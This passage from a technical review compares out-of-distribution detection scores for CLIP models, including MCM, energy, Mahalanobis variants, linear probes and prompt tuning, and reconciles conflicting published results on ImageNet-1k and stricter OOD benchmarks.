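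Adaloglou and colleagues compared these scores in 2023 on CLIP ViT-G/14, without fine-tuning it. The model has a 1.8-billion-parameter image encoder and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. The table gives AUROC, with ImageNet-1k as ID in the first two columns and CIFAR-10 in the last.

| Score | ID data needed | ImageNet-O | NINCO | CIFAR-100 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis with k-means clusters | images | 87.6% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
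| Nearest neighbour | images | 88.0% | 84.0% | 98.2% |
| Mahalanobis | images and labels | 88.1% | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | images and labels | 92.4% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| Softmax over prompts | class names | 88.1% | 83.4% | 97.3% |

The score in the first row replaces the class means with the centres of automatically found clusters, using as many clusters as there are classes. It does almost as well as the ordinary Mahalanobis score, so knowing the true classes adds very little. Subtracting the overall distance adds much more, about 11 points on average over four benchmarks, with the largest gain when CIFAR-100 was ID. The ordinary score's main weakness on this model therefore seems to be its sensitivity to variation unrelated to class, rather than poorly chosen means.

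The last row is their reproduction of MCM. Relative Mahalanobis beats it by four points on ImageNet-O and six on NINCO, which qualifies the 2022 conclusion that visual features alone are inferior. The two studies used different models and mostly different OOD images, and relative Mahalanobis has the advantage of using labelled photographs. Still, CLIP's image features clearly contain the information needed to detect OOD images, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score uses it poorly.

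Adaloglou and colleagues compared all these scores only on ViT-G/14, so it is unclear whether the same ranking holds for smaller CLIP models. They tested the nearest-neighbour score, however, on CLIP models of many sizes. In each of four benchmarks, models that classified the ID images more accurately also detected OOD images better, and a linear fit explained over 92% of the variation in AUROC. They measured accuracy with a 20-nearest-neighbour classifier, so accuracy and AUROC both depend on how well the features group similar images. The trend suggests that nearest-neighbour detection improves with better CLIP models, but it doesn't establish whether relative Mahalanobis has the same lead over it at every size.

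Müller and Hein's results suggest that the covariance still helps once feature lengths no longer matter. On the fine-tuned CLIP-B/16 model, a nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 49.4% on NINCO, compared with 35.8% for Mahalanobis++. Both ignore feature length, but only Mahalanobis++ gives less weight to directions in which ID images vary a lot. Their nearest-neighbour score used the distance to the 1,000th-nearest image, so it is not quite the same as one that uses the nearest. On the same dataset, the relative score lost its advantage over ordinary Mahalanobis after normalisation. Averaged over all 44 models, FPR95 was 49.2% for relative and 53.8% for ordinary Mahalanobis with the original features, but 43.2% and 42.9% with normalised ones. Normalising the features may therefore be enough for a model fine-tuned on the ID classes, but for frozen CLIP it would be sensible to try both normalisation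 and the relative score.

Scores based on image features are also vulnerable to adversarial changes to the image. Adaloglou and colleagues altered OOD images slightly so that their features would match those of a randomly chosen ID image. On ViT-G/14 with CIFAR-100 as ID, this reduced the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 87.6% to 50.3%, even after they removed the matched image from the stored collection. Prompt-based scores are vulnerable too because they use the same image embedding, and the softmax score also fell to chance.

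### With only a few labelled images

The warning from Ming and colleagues about scarce images does apply when a user has only, say, 16 labelled photographs per class. That is enough to estimate a class mean usably, but the covariance is much harder to estimate.

The covariance matrix of 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and 100 classes with 16 images each provide only 1,600 feature vectors to estimate them. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances would range from about 0.17 to 2.5. Inverting the matrix would then multiply squared differences by nearly 6 in some directions and by only 0.4 in others, just by chance. With the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1k, the estimated variances would stay between 0.96 and 1.04.

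Short class lists make this worse, because all classes contribute images to the same covariance estimate. Ten classes with 16 images each leave at most 150 independent differences from the class means, so a 512-by-512 covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting, which moves the score closer to Euclidean distance. The relative score may be less affected, since errors in the within-class covariance enter both of its distances and partly cancel. Nearest-neighbour cosine needs no covariance matrix, but with so few stored images, an unusual ID photograph may have no close neighbour.

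## Scores after training a linear layer or the prompts

Labelled ID images can be used to estimate class means and a covariance matrix, and also to train part of the classifier, either a new linear layer on CLIP's frozen image features or the prompts. The formulas for MSP, maximum logit and energy stay the same after this training, but the scores can rank images quite differently.

### What cross-entropy does to the average logit

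A linear probe computes z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c. For a training image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight vector w_c is

(p_c − 1) · f(x) if c = y, and p_c · f(x) otherwise

The probabilities p_c sum to one, so the gradients of all K weight vectors sum to zero. Each training step therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, and also the sum of the biases. If the weights start close to zero, as they usually do, the average logit stays close to zero for every image, ID or OOD. This holds for gradient descent with or without momentum, but only roughly for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

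An image's average similarity to CLIP's prompts is well above zero and varies from image to image, so MCM benefits from subtracting it. With a linear probe, there is little to subtract, because the largest logit already shows how far the best class stands above the rest. The probe's logits are also unbounded and can depend on the length of f(x), so their size is informative again.

To see the effect on each score in the four-image example, suppose a probe produced the same similarities, but with each image's average subtracted and the result multiplied by 100.

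| Image | Status | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 0.999 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| B | ID | 0.62 | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| C | OOD | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| D | OOD | 0.996 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Maximum logit and energy now rank both ID images above both OOD images. MSP is unchanged and still ranks B last because of B's near-tie. Real training would also change the weights in other ways, but the example suggests that energy should beat MSP on a probe when many classes look alike.

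### The linear probe on ImageNet-1k

ImageNet-1k is such a list, and Ming and colleagues found a large difference there. They trained a linear layer on the frozen image features of CLIP-B/16 and computed both scores from its logits. The table gives FPR95, with average AUROC in the last row.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 40.89% | 21.59% |
| SUN | 65.81% | 34.28% |
| Places | 67.90% | 36.64% |
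| Textures | 64.96% | 51.18% |
| Average | 59.89% | 35.92% |
| Average AUROC | 82.04% | 92.26% |

With the larger CLIP-L/14, average FPR95 was 53.7% for MSP and 29.4% for energy. Ming and colleagues list among their contributions that zero-shot MCM outperforms methods that require training. MCM did beat MSP on the probe, but energy on the probe beat MCM at both model sizes.

The energy result of 35.92% comes from a trained layer, not the text-prompt classifier. With prompts, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports an FPR95 of 97.2% and an AUROC of 37.0% for energy on ImageNet-1k, which is worse than chance. It is therefore a mistake to list 35.92% as a zero-shot energy result.

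Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, added a classification layer to CLIP-B/16 and trained it on ImageNet-1k together with the last two blocks of the image encoder. A table by Zhu and colleagues contains exactly the same figures for ODIN, the high-temperature softmax method, but lists them under "post-hoc" methods, separate from the methods that involve tuning.

The results from Tao and colleagues also support the argument about the average logit. If that average is nearly the same for all images, a high-temperature softmax and energy should rank images similarly, because the first measures the maximum logit minus the average and the second mostly measures the maximum. ODIN, which uses a high-temperature softmax, had an average FPR95 of 47.75% and an AUROC of 88.8%, close to energy's 47.67% and 88.9%. MSP's average FPR95 was much worse, at 67.3%.

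Training more of the model did not help these scores. Energy's FPR95 of 47.7% is worse than the 35.9% Ming and colleagues got with a frozen encoder, although the two training procedures may differ in other ways. Tao and colleagues did better by training against artificial OOD examples. They took the ID feature vectors farthest from their neighbours, added random noise, kept the noisy vectors farthest from the ID data, and trained a small network to distinguish these from real ID features. They got an FPR95 of 37.9% using the class prompts as fixed class vectors and the MCM formula as the score.

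### When energy loses its advantage

The best score varies among trained classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares three logit scores on networks trained with labels and finds that MSP does best on a ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

The order also reversed on CLIP when Ming and Li trained a linear probe on Caltech-101 with 16 images per class. FPR95 was 14.0% for MSP and 21.4% for energy. The two were nearly equal on SUN and Places, and most of the difference came from iNaturalist, where energy accepted 33.8% of the plants and MSP 11.8%. Caltech-101 has fewer look-alike classes than ImageNet-1k, so near-ties between classes hurt MSP less.

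Ming and Li attribute the probe's weak results compared with tuned prompts to overfitting. The probe learns a separate weight vector for every class from only about 1,600 images in total. Its best AUROC was 97.05%, while MCM reached 97.08% using only the class names, so the labels brought practically no gain in detection.

*CORE* (2026) points out that no score computed from a linear layer's logits can detect an OOD image that produces confident logits. If a probe trained on dog breeds gives a wolf the same logits as a husky, no formula applied to those logits can separate the two, even if their image features differ in a direction that doesn't affect the logits.

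### Three ways to adapt CLIP with a few images

CoOp, the simplest form of prompt learning, replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with trainable vectors. Ming and Li used four, initialised to the embeddings of those words. With both encoders frozen, training adjusts only these vectors to minimise the cross-entropy of CLIP's usual softmax over the classes.

CoCoOp makes the prompt depend on the image to reduce overfitting. A small network turns each image's features into a vector and adds it to all the context vectors. The class embeddings then differ from image to image, so the detector must recompute them each time.

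Tip-Adapter leaves the prompts alone and stores the features of the labelled images. Its similarity for class c is

s_c + α · (average over the stored images of class c of exp(−β(1 − r)))

where r is the cosine similarity between the new image and a stored one, β controls how quickly less similar images lose influence, and α sets the weight of the stored images. Tip-Adapter needs no training. A variant, Tip-Adapter-F, treats the stored features as adjustable and trains them.

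CoOp and CoCoOp still produce cosine similarities, and all class embeddings depend on the same few context vectors. The argument that a linear probe's average logit is fixed therefore does not apply to them, so subtracting the average should remain useful.

### Which score works best after tuning

Ming and Li tested this on Caltech-101 with CLIP-B/16 and 16 images per class. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the usual four OOD sets.

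| Adaptation | MSP | Energy | Maximum similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 58.61% | 37.96% | 15.28% |
| Tip-Adapter | 16.15% | 17.70% | 13.86% | 6.19% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 20.05% | 17.26% | 14.78% | 6.07% |
| CoOp | 26.66% | 10.46% | 8.35% | 6.41% |
| CoCoOp | 19.13% | 10.65% | 5.94% | 5.02% |

MCM was the best score in every row, but its lead shrank considerably. With CoOp, energy improved by 48 points and ended four points behind MCM. Maximum similarity still led on narrow class lists, as it had without training. With CoOp on Food-101, for example, its FPR95 was 0.4%, compared with 2.7% for MCM.

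MSP is the exception, since CoOp made it nearly nine points worse on Caltech-101. The two versions of Tip-Adapter help isolate the cause because they start from the same stored images and differ only in whether cross-entropy training follows. On Stanford-Cars, training raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.4% but raised MSP's FPR95 from 4.9% to 14.9%. MSP also got worse on the other three small datasets. A likely reason is that training raises the softmax probability of the correct class, which is almost what MSP measures, but the loss has no term that keeps the highest probability low for OOD images. CoOp did improve MSP on Oxford-Pets, however, lowering its FPR95 from 28.0% to 15.6%.

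On ImageNet-1k, CoOp with MCM reached an average FPR95 of 37.74%, about seven points better than CoOp with maximum similarity and slightly better than zero-shot MCM on the larger CLIP-L/14. The scores ranked in the same order on two other OOD sets, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O (photographs from varied categories).

| OOD images | MSP | Maximum similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 56.89% | 39.18% | 36.68% |
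| ImageNet-O | 77.20% | 70.75% | 61.50% |

The size of the gain from CoOp on ImageNet-1k is less certain than the order of the scores. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) trained CoOp on the same model and measured an FPR95 of 44.2% on the same four OOD sets, no better than zero-shot MCM. LoCoOp, a version of CoOp that uses the backgrounds of ID photographs as OOD examples, has an FPR95 of 38.9% in their table and 28.7% in that of Zhu and colleagues. Because results for the same method differ this much between papers, a lead of a few points between methods from separate papers is weak evidence that one is better.

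### A few degrees matter

Ming and Li tried to explain the improvement by examining the angle between each image and its nearest class prompt. On Caltech-101, CoOp and CoCoOp made this angle smaller for ID images and larger for OOD images. CoCoOp reduced the angle for ID images more than CoOp did. The overall change was only a few degrees.

This is a large shift for CLIP. Near 73 degrees, one degree changes the cosine similarity by about 0.017. In the earlier zero-shot ImageNet-1k measurements, the average highest similarity corresponds to 72.1 degrees for ID images, 73.3 for Textures and 74.6 for iNaturalist. The average difference between ID and OOD images is thus only one to three degrees, and a shift of that size in the right direction could double that difference.

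The reason the angles grow for OOD images is less obvious, since training never includes such images and the loss does not depend on the overall level of the similarities. The tuned prompts may lose some of the general resemblance to photographs that "a photo of a" gave them, but the angles alone are not enough to confirm this.

### COOkeD: averaging three classifiers

Instead of choosing between prompts and trained layers, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, combine them. They run three classifiers on each image: an ordinary network trained on the ID classes, a linear probe on CLIP's image features, and zero-shot CLIP. Each produces softmax probabilities, and the method averages them class by class:

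p_c = (p_c from the network + p_c from the probe + p_c from the prompts) / 3

The score is the negative entropy of the averaged probabilities, Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is high when one class has most of the probability.

Averaging the classifiers' probabilities before scoring lets the method detect disagreement between them. Suppose there are three classes and each classifier gives 90% to a different one and 5% to each of the others. The averaged probabilities are all 33%, which correctly indicates uncertainty. Averaging the three MSPs would instead give 90%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that averaging the MSPs was consistently the worst option they tried.

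The softmax over the prompts must use CLIP's own logit scale here, even though MSP at that scale is a poor score by itself. At τ = 1, CLIP would give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of about 0.001, so it would contribute almost nothing to the average.

The three classifiers make different errors because they were trained on different data. Zero-shot CLIP is unaffected by wrong labels in the ID data, but it does badly on kinds of image that its pre-training covered poorly, such as satellite photographs. The network and the probe can learn to classify such images from labels, but they are less accurate when the labels are wrong or when test images look different from the training images. The next table shows the result on ImageNet-1k with ResNet-18 as the ordinary network, CLIP-B/16 as the CLIP model, and MSP as the score.

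| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC, NINCO | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| Linear probe | 74.6% | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.0% | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Average of all three | 77.3% | 82.2% | 93.0% |

No single classifier is much better than the others, but averaging them beats the best one by about four points on both OOD sets. This could only happen if they often fail on different images.

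A larger comparison used a ResNet-50, the entropy score and five OOD sets. COOkeD reached an average AUROC of 84.9% with CLIP-B/16 and 88.5% with CLIP-L/14, compared with 80.6% for MSP on the ResNet-50 alone. Leaving out the linear probe lowered COOkeD's average by only 0.1 points with CLIP-B/16 and by 1.4 with CLIP-L/14. But SCALE, which rescales the ResNet-50's internal activations and needs no CLIP model, reached 88.9%, and CombOOD reached 92.7%. COOkeD did better than both on CIFAR-100.

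The benefit does not depend entirely on CLIP either. A ResNet-50 combined with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k reached 84.4%, almost the same as the 84.8% of a ResNet-50 combined with zero-shot CLIP-B/16. CLIP's main advantage there is that it needs no further training. A weak model can also make the combination worse than the stronger model alone. When the ID classes were textures and the OOD images showed other textures, the probe alone had an AUROC of 80.7%, zero-shot CLIP 59.6% and the combination 77.7%.

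### Energy on fused logits

*Beyond Raw Similarity* combines tuned and untuned versions of CLIP inside a single set of logits. Tamang and colleagues keep a frozen image embedding v_0 and a frozen prompt embedding t_0 for each class, and train an adapted version of each, v_a and t_a. The similarity for a class is the sum of all four pairings:

(v_0 + v_a) · (t_0 + t_a) = v_0 · t_0 + v_0 · t_a + v_a · t_0 + v_a · t_a

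They train on this sum with cross-entropy and use its energy as the OOD score. Because they first multiply the similarities by CLIP's logit scale, the energy is close to a maximum rather than an average. On ImageNet-1k, this score gave an average FPR95 of 18.5% across the usual four OOD sets.

These experiments do not show that energy is the best score after tuning, because they compare whole methods and different combinations of pairings rather than energy with MCM or maximum similarity on the same fused logits. Ming and Li's tables are more direct evidence on that question, and they favour MCM on varied class lists.

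The combinations are informative in their own right:

| Pairings included | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Frozen image, frozen prompt | 42.6% |
| Adapted image, adapted prompt | 45.9% |
| Both of the above | 46.6% |
| Adapted prompt with both images | 21.4% |
| Adapted image with both prompts | 41.8% |
| All four | 18.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing the frozen image embedding with the tuned prompts. Tamang and colleagues explain the gain as a consistency check, in which an OOD image goes undetected only if both the adapted and the frozen model score it as in-distribution. That can't fully explain the gain, because adding the frozen pairing to the adapted one should then have helped, and it did not. The figures also need some caution, because the fully frozen pairing has nothing to train, yet its reported AUROC has a standard deviation of 2.6 points across runs.

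Their mathematical guarantee is of little use at the angles that CLIP produces. It separates ID from OOD images if every image-prompt pairing for an ID image lies within some angle ε and adaptation moves an OOD image's embedding, or its prompt's, by more than 2ε. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 72 degrees from its best frozen prompt, so the embedding would have to move by more than 144 degrees. Ming and Li measured changes of a few degrees.

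### What the labels cost

All these methods except zero-shot CLIP need labelled images of the ID classes, and even 16 per class adds up to 16,000 for ImageNet-1k. The trained part is also specific to one task. Ming and colleagues stress that a new class list requires training and storing another model, whereas MCM needs only the new class names. COOkeD also runs two image models on every test image.

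The same is true of many results described as coming from a frozen model. For instance, *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) fits a logistic probe to its reference images before computing MSP, maximum logit, energy or ODIN, because the frozen network has no classification layer. These scores therefore depend on a probe trained for the task, even though the encoder was not trained on it.

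More labels do not reliably improve detection. On Caltech-101, Ming and Li found that maximum similarity and MCM improved as the number of images per class rose. On ImageNet-1k, Tamang and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily between one and 32 images per class, while detection fluctuated and was best at one and 16.

A classifier can also learn a shortcut during training. In the Waterbirds training images, the background correlates with the type of bird. The OOD images share those backgrounds but do not show a bird. Ming and colleagues found that MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP model accepted 39.6% of these OOD images, compared with 5.9% for zero-shot MCM. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning on images with this correlation.

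## Results on ImageNet-1k

Most research on OOD detection with CLIP uses ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, so each score has several published results there, which do not always agree. For the energy score on prompts, FPR95 ranges from about 55%, which is moderately useful, to about 97%, which is worse than chance.

### The usual test and the stricter ones

The usual test treats the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k as ID and takes its OOD images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Researchers assembled these four sets in 2021, keeping only categories that do not overlap with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they did not inspect every photograph. The reported average weights the four sets equally.

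Stricter tests use harder OOD images, as in ImageNet-O, or more carefully checked ones, as in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. OpenOOD v1.5, a standardised benchmark, combines five OOD datasets. NINCO and SSB-hard are "near-OOD", meaning that their classes resemble those of ImageNet-1k. The other three are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

The choice of out-of-distribution test sets affects the average FPR95 more than most changes of method do. Using the MCM score with the same CLIP-B/16 model throughout, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports an FPR95 of 32% on iNaturalist, 44% on OpenImage-O, 60% on Textures, 80% on NINCO and 89% on SSB-hard.

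### Zero-shot results from 2022 to 2026

The table below covers only CLIP-B/16, but the weights differ between papers. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's released weights. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs. The other papers cite the original CLIP, so the table lists their weights as OpenAI's. A dash under temperature means that the score has no temperature or that the paper's main text doesn't give its value.

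| OOD sets | Score | Source | Weights | τ | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual four | MCM | Ming and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | 1 | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| Usual four | Maximum similarity | Ming and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | – | 69.08% | 83.59% |
| Usual four | MSP | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LAION-2B | – | 76.22% | 74.68% |
| Usual four | Maximum similarity | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LAION-2B | – | 52.49% | 88.82% |
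| Usual four | Energy | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LAION-2B | – | 54.80% | 88.48% |
| Usual four | Energy | Cao and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI | – | 82.21% | 79.57% |
| NINCO, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD | Energy | Liang and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | – | 81.61% | 74.8% |
| NINCO, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD | Maximum similarity | Liang and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | – | 77.47% | 76.96% |
| NINCO, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD | MCM | Liang and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | – | 78.83% | 77.15% |
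| NINCO, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD | LogitGap | Liang and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | – | 75.18% | 79.23% |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | MSP | *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, 2026 | OpenAI | 0.01 | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | Maximum similarity | *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, 2026 | OpenAI | – | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | Energy | *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | 97.1% | 41.2% |
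| OpenOOD v1.5 | MCM | *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, 2026 | OpenAI | – | 60.7% | 81.9% |

The 2022 MCM result is the most dependable figure in the table. Cao and colleagues got 42.77% on the usual test in 2024, and *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports 42.7% from a 2026 rerun.

On the usual test, MCM's FPR95 is 26 points lower than that of maximum similarity. It is lower on all four sets, by 31 points on iNaturalist, 29 on Textures, 27 on SUN and 19 on Places. The iNaturalist result supports the earlier suggestion that subtracting the average similarity helps mostly by removing variation within each group. Liang and colleagues found that the subtraction widens the average difference between ID and iNaturalist images only from 0.043 to 0.049. FPR95 still falls by half, from 61.7% to 30.9%.

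Cao and colleagues list MSP at 59.89% on the usual test, but this is the linear-probe result from 2022, not a zero-shot one. Wang and colleagues computed MSP from prompts but copied their MCM figure from Ming and colleagues, who used different weights. The apparent 33-point advantage of MCM in their table therefore cannot be attributed to temperature. With the same weights on OpenOOD v1.5, the advantage is about six points.

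### Why the energy figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from figures that do not belong in the comparison. Wang and colleagues also report 67.03% for energy, but on CLIP-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches. The 35.92% from 2022 comes from a linear probe. The FPR95 of 97.2% and AUROC of 37.0% in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* are for PE-Core-B/16, a newer image-text model, not CLIP. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists exactly the same ten figures for energy as Cao and colleagues, so these were almost certainly reprinted rather than measured again.

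The CLIP-B/16 results of 54.8%, 82.2% and 97.1% remain to be explained. Only the 97.1% result has a stated temperature, τ = 1. At this temperature, energy is practically the average similarity, and the temperature analysis predicts that it will rank ID and OOD images in the wrong order. The measured AUROC of 41.2% is below chance, consistent with this prediction.

If this analysis is right, Cao and colleagues cannot have used τ = 1, because their AUROCs are well above chance: 85% on iNaturalist, 84% on SUN, 83% on Places and 66% on Textures. They probably applied the energy formula to CLIP's scaled logits, which amounts to τ = 0.01. This inference can be tested against a second prediction.

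At τ = 0.01, energy equals the maximum similarity plus 0.01 · log(1/MSP). The added term is 0.004 for an ID image with an MSP of 0.7 and 0.016 for an OOD image with an MSP of 0.2, so it raises the OOD image's score by 0.012 more. The average difference in maximum similarity is 0.043 between ID and iNaturalist images but only 0.021 between ID and Textures images. Energy should therefore do worse than maximum similarity everywhere, with the greatest loss in ranking on Textures.

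| OOD images | AUROC, maximum similarity | AUROC, energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.31% | 85.09% | 4.2 |
| SUN | 87.43% | 84.24% | 3.2 |
| Places | 85.95% | 83.38% | 2.6 |
| Textures | 71.68% | 65.56% | 6.1 |

Both columns come from Cao and colleagues, and both predictions hold. The 2025 energy result from Liang and colleagues also fits τ = 0.01, since its AUROC of 74.8% is two points below that of maximum similarity and far above chance.

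The 97.1% was measured on different OOD sets as well as at a different temperature. Maximum similarity has no temperature, so it can serve as a control. Its AUROC is about seven points lower on OpenOOD v1.5 than on the usual test, while energy's is 38 points lower, so the harder images can explain only a small part of energy's drop.

Temperature explains less of the difference between the 54.8% that Wang and colleagues got and the 82.2% that Cao and colleagues got. Of those 27 points, 17 also appear with maximum similarity, which was 52.5% and 69.1% respectively. Nearly all of the 17-point gap comes from two of the four sets, Textures and SUN. On Textures, maximum similarity accepts 87% of the images with OpenAI's weights and 49% with the LAION-2B weights, and on SUN it accepts 64% and 45%. On iNaturalist, the two papers agree to within a point.

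The weights are an obvious possible explanation, but the two papers probably also used different prompts. Wang and colleagues combine a pool of prompts for each class. Maximum similarity is higher for images that resemble whatever all the prompts have in common. MCM cancels this shared component, so the wording of the prompts could affect maximum similarity much more. Neither paper includes an experiment that separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompts.

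The other 10 or 11 points arise because energy is 13 points worse than maximum similarity in one paper and only two points worse in the other. This difference may come from how Wang and colleagues combine their prompts. They normalise each embedding to unit length, but describe a class vector as the sum of its prompt embeddings. If they did not normalise this sum, ten similar prompts would make the logits almost ten times as large, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature tenfold. Energy would then nearly equal the maximum.

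This would also explain the poor MSP result that Wang and colleagues reported. At a very low temperature, MSP depends only on the closest rival class. LogitGap with a single rival does the same, and on ImageNet-100 it had an FPR95 of 76%, compared with 47% for maximum similarity. Wang and colleagues found 76% for MSP and 52% for maximum similarity. The similar results support this explanation, but only their code could confirm it.

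Energy results on CLIP mean little unless the temperature is reported. At τ = 1, the score is useless on ImageNet-1k. At about τ = 0.01, it behaves like maximum similarity but performs slightly worse, with an FPR95 nearer 55% or 82% depending on the weights and prompts.

### Larger models and averaged prompts

In 2022, Ming and colleagues found that MCM improved with a larger model. On the usual test, average FPR95 fell from 42.74% with CLIP-B/16 to 38.17% with CLIP-L/14, and classification accuracy rose by six points to 73.3%. Most of the FPR95 gain came from the scene datasets, SUN and Places, where it fell by about nine points each, but it rose by two points on Textures.

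A later comparison by Peng and colleagues does not confirm the overall gain from the larger model. It lists MCM at 43.93% with CLIP-B/16 and 44.16% with CLIP-L/14. As in 2022, the larger model does better on SUN and Places and worse on Textures, but here it also does worse on iNaturalist. The two papers' results for MCM on CLIP-L/14 differ by six points, more than the improvement Ming and colleagues reported. Different prompts could explain the gap, though neither paper tests this. The gains between smaller models are clearer. Peng and colleagues list 55.9% for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 50.0% for CLIP-B/32, both much worse than CLIP-B/16.

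The type of image encoder seems to matter less than its size. Ming and colleagues also tried RN50x4, a CLIP model with a larger convolutional network and roughly as many parameters as CLIP-B/16. Its FPR95 was 45.3%, less than three points worse than that of CLIP-B/16.

Averaging the embeddings of several prompts per class adds no computation when the detector runs, because the averages can be computed in advance. Ming and colleagues averaged five prompts: "A photo of a", "A blurry photo of a", "A photo of many", "A photo of the large" and "A photo of the small", each followed by the class name. With CLIP-L/14, this lowered FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23%. Comparing 35.23% with the CLIP-B/16 result of 42.74% would more than double the apparent gain, because the difference would also include the change of model. The five prompts did slightly better than the 80 that Radford and colleagues had written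 for classification.

MCM subtracts the average prompt embedding, so wording that shifts all the class embeddings equally has almost no effect on it. Any benefit from averaging prompts must come from wording that affects some class names differently from others, such as "a photo of many", which suits oranges better than volcanoes. This may be why the gain is small and unreliable. Cao and colleagues tried prompt averaging with several image encoders, and only their own method, of those they compared, improved with every encoder.

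### ImageNet objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected the usual OOD test sets in 2023 and found that 59.5% of the images in Places, 25.6% in Textures and 2.5% in iNaturalist are not OOD. For example, a photograph of a hayfield is labelled OOD because "hayfield" is not an ImageNet-1k class, but it shows hay, which is one.

A perfect detector would accept about 95% of the images that show an ID object and none of the others. Given these shares, its FPR95 would be roughly 57% on Places, 24% on Textures and 2% on iNaturalist.

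MCM's FPR95 of 44.7% on Places is lower than a perfect detector's would be, so MCM must be rejecting many photographs that contain ImageNet objects. This is perhaps because the objects are small or in the background, whereas ImageNet photographs usually show one main object. A detector can therefore lower its FPR95 on Places by becoming worse at noticing ID objects. As an extreme example, Cao and colleagues added the names of the actual Places categories to the prompts, and FPR95 fell to 13.2%. With "hayfield" among the prompts, CLIP can match a photograph of a hayfield to the scene instead of to "hay".

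The Places results should therefore count for little in a comparison of scores. Contamination matters much less on iNaturalist, where accepting every contaminated image would add only 2.5 points to a score's FPR95, so it cannot explain MCM's 31-point lead over maximum similarity there.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* also reports a different kind of overlap, a photograph of an igloo that appears in both Places and the ImageNet validation set. The two copies are aligned at 600 by 480 pixels, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical. The rest differ only as expected from saving the file again. The test counts one copy as ID and the other as OOD, so a detector that gives both the same label gets one wrong. A single pair has no noticeable effect on the averages, but it shows that nobody had compared the two datasets image by image.

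The same paper also reports that 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposedly OOD images pass a similarity threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. This result is easy to misread because the similarity is between images and involves no prompts. The test puts 25 ImageNet validation images per class in a reference gallery and holds out the other 25. It then uses CLIP-B/16's image embeddings to find the most similar gallery image for each held-out image and for each of 5,000 images from every OOD set.

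The percentages are the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score, and since random scoring would give 95%, this score does no better than chance at that threshold. The paper itself notes that the percentages do not estimate contamination. In iNaturalist, at least 93.7% of images pass the threshold, but only about 2.5% contain an ImageNet object. A plant can look much like something in ImageNet without belonging to any of its classes. MCM uses the same image embeddings and rejects more than half of the OOD images, so the percentages do not show that CLIP cannot tell the images apart. The finding instead suggests that nearest-neighbour detection is unreliable with a small model and few reference images.

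### What remains on cleaner sets

MCM's large lead over maximum similarity does not hold on the stricter sets that Liang and colleagues used. The table gives FPR95, and the earlier table gives average AUROC.

| OOD images | Energy | Maximum similarity | MCM | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 84.11% | 79.41% | 79.67% | 76.83% |
| ImageNet-O | 81.60% | 77.15% | 75.85% | 72.35% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 79.12% | 75.85% | 80.98% | 76.37% |

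MCM is slightly better on ImageNet-O, maximum similarity is five points better on ImageNet-OOD, and the two are practically equal on NINCO. About three-quarters or more of the OOD images pass under every score, so none would be much use as a filter at this threshold.

On OpenOOD v1.5, MCM still leads maximum similarity by 15 points. Most of that lead probably comes from iNaturalist and Textures, the two sets that the benchmark shares with the usual test. If MCM's advantage on them is the same as in 2022, they account for about four-fifths of the lead, and NINCO contributes nothing. This suggests that subtracting the average similarity helps with images that are unlike anything on the class list, but not reliably with images of a class that closely resembles one of the 1,000.

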